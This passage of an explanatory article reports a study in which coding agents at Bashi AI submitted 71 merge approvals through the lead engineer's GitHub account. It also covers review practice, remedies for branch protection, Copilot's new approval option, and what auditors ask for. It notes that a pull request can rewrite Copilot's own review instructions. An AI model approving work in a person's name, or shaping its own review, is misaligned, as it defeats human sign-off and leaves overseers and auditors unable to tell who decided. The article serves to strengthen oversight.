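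Lopopolo's rule about timeouts at OpenAI also began as text, but the team later enforced it with a linter. Some corrections, such as a request for clearer reports, could not be enforced by a program, but a team can enforce a ban on merging by giving a research agent an account that lacks permission to merge. Manji sorted the 45 corrections with a model's help, and nobody checked the sorting independently, so the exact split is less certain than the counts of merges.

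### What the engineers tested

Manji also asked the two engineers how they review. On a scale of 1 to 5, one gave a 3 and the other a 4 to the statement that they read and understand every changed line of agents' pull requests. The engineer who gave a 3 has review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post.

The amount of code helps explain this. Engineers gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they gave any. A pull request that Manji chose as typical of those that engineers approved had 922 changed lines. At that size, an engineer who read everything would have read about 6,000 lines a day, on top of their own work.

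Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. The first ran an agent's new test five times. It had passed in CI but failed three of these runs, and the team fixed it before the merge. The second engineer tried boundary values, which for the online shop would mean cancelling an order exactly 60 minutes after placing it. Reading the changed code by itself, "like a model would", had added little.

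Their explanation is plausible. Agents have usually read the changed lines already, so a person who only rereads them has no new information, whereas real customer data or a repeated run can reveal something the agents did not know. An engineer who only checks the agents' findings may also overlook whatever the agents missed, as in the earlier experiment where reviewers who started from a machine's comments searched less elsewhere. Still, the explanation is based on what two people recalled when answering their manager.

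The first engineer's reviews also show how a clear human decision can fail to be carried out. On 16 October the engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix. GitHub does not enforce conditions written in the text of an approval, so a reviewer who wants something fixed first has to request changes rather than approve.

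### A study by the person in charge

Manji directed the agents, could override the rules, chose which incidents to record and drafted the paper with Claude's help. The repository and transcripts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the figures, though Manji plans to release the scripts behind them. Agents helped write the log that dates some of the changes to branch protection. The final period lasted only two weeks, at one company with three engineers.

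The 27% is therefore a poor guide to other companies. A company with more reviewers, or with a lead who approves changes personally, could have a far lower share. The finding about the records depends much less on the sample, because a single approval of this kind shows that GitHub's record does not distinguish a person from an agent using that person's account. Manji had little to gain from publishing this finding shortly before an audit, which makes it more believable.

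The study has no figures on defects or production incidents, so it can't show whether the 71 changes were worse than the 192 that an engineer's account approved, or whether reading them would have prevented harm.

### Recording who decided

Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own accounts. This is not enough alone, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The approval rule therefore has to exclude agents' approvals, for instance by requiring approval from a human code owner, as Anthropic also advises its customers. Agents could still comment, open pull requests and merge approved ones, but only people could change the protection settings.

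A newer GitHub feature could help by letting a company require approvals from a particular team for particular files, such as two from the security team for any change to sign-in code (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). GitHub also has a rule that the developer who requests a change from its own coding agent cannot supply the required approval. All these rules fail if an agent can log in as one of the people whose approval counts.

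The team also needs a record of who decided. An agent's note that the lead agreed to a change is weak evidence, since the agent could write it whether or not the lead agreed. A person could instead approve from an account that no agent can use, or with a physical key like the one Yubico and Delinea offer. Manji recommends that teams also state what an approval means. For the engineer who works with review agents, it means that they checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they read all the code.

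For Manji, this would have meant personally approving about seven changes each working day of the final period. Just confirming them would take a few minutes, but reading the changes first could take most of the day. So the remedy would make it clear who decided, but the decisions would not necessarily be better informed.

Of the eight items on Manji's checklist for other teams, the company had only one in place during the study, which was to have merge tools read the result of the required test itself. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji plans to give them their own identity before the audit and to disclose the approvals that agents submitted.

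### Copilot's approvals

Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has let administrators authorise its AI reviewer, Copilot, to approve changes openly, with its approvals counting towards the number a repository requires. Administrators can allow this across a company or in chosen repositories, and can limit it to certain files. Any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. By default, Copilot only comments and gives an opinion on whether the change is ready, which does not count as an approval.

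Many teams could use the new option, because Copilot already does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. The announcement of the option includes no figures on how often Copilot approves changes it should have rejected.

For an auditor, an approval in Copilot's name is better evidence than the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, because it is clear that a machine gave it. But it counts the same as a colleague's, so if the online shop requires one approval, Copilot's can meet the rule without a second person. Vercel let its own agent's approval satisfy branch protection this way for low-risk changes. It says it stayed compliant throughout, but it sells the agent and so has an interest in saying so.

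According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot follows the review instructions in the branch it is reviewing, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review. This matters much more once Copilot's approval counts, and a careful administrator would not let Copilot approve changes to the instruction files.

Some organisations keep the decision with people. Under the British Ministry of Justice's guide *Copilot code review*, Copilot's comments do not replace human review, and every pull request must still go through the existing approval process.

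### What auditors ask for

The accounting profession has said little about approvals by agents. Schellman, which performs SOC audits, wrote in an undated article that the AICPA had not yet set concrete requirements for AI. The wording of CC8.1 does not rule out automated approval, so a company could probably use it if it described the arrangement honestly. A company whose controls require approval by a separate individual, as METR's do, would first have to rewrite those controls.

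The AICPA has been more concerned with the quality of SOC 2 audits in general. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that AICPA staff planned to start contacting the people who inspect SOC 2 auditors' work in June 2026 to offer them guidance. This would include an article on how promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the audits' credibility. An auditor in a hurry is unlikely to ask who actually gave an approval that looks normal.

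Manji cites a stricter draft standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that would require two trusted persons to agree to each change to a protected branch. Under that wording, neither Copilot nor an agent using the lead's account could count as the second person.

PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests testing whether a company could reconstruct every step of an agent's transaction if an auditor picked one at random. The test is meant for business software such as accounting systems, but it works for code too. For each of the 71 merges, Manji could produce the code, the test results and the transcript of the session that submitted the approval. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so a company that wants them for a longer audit has to save them. Even a complete set of transcripts would not have shown who decided to accept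 each change.
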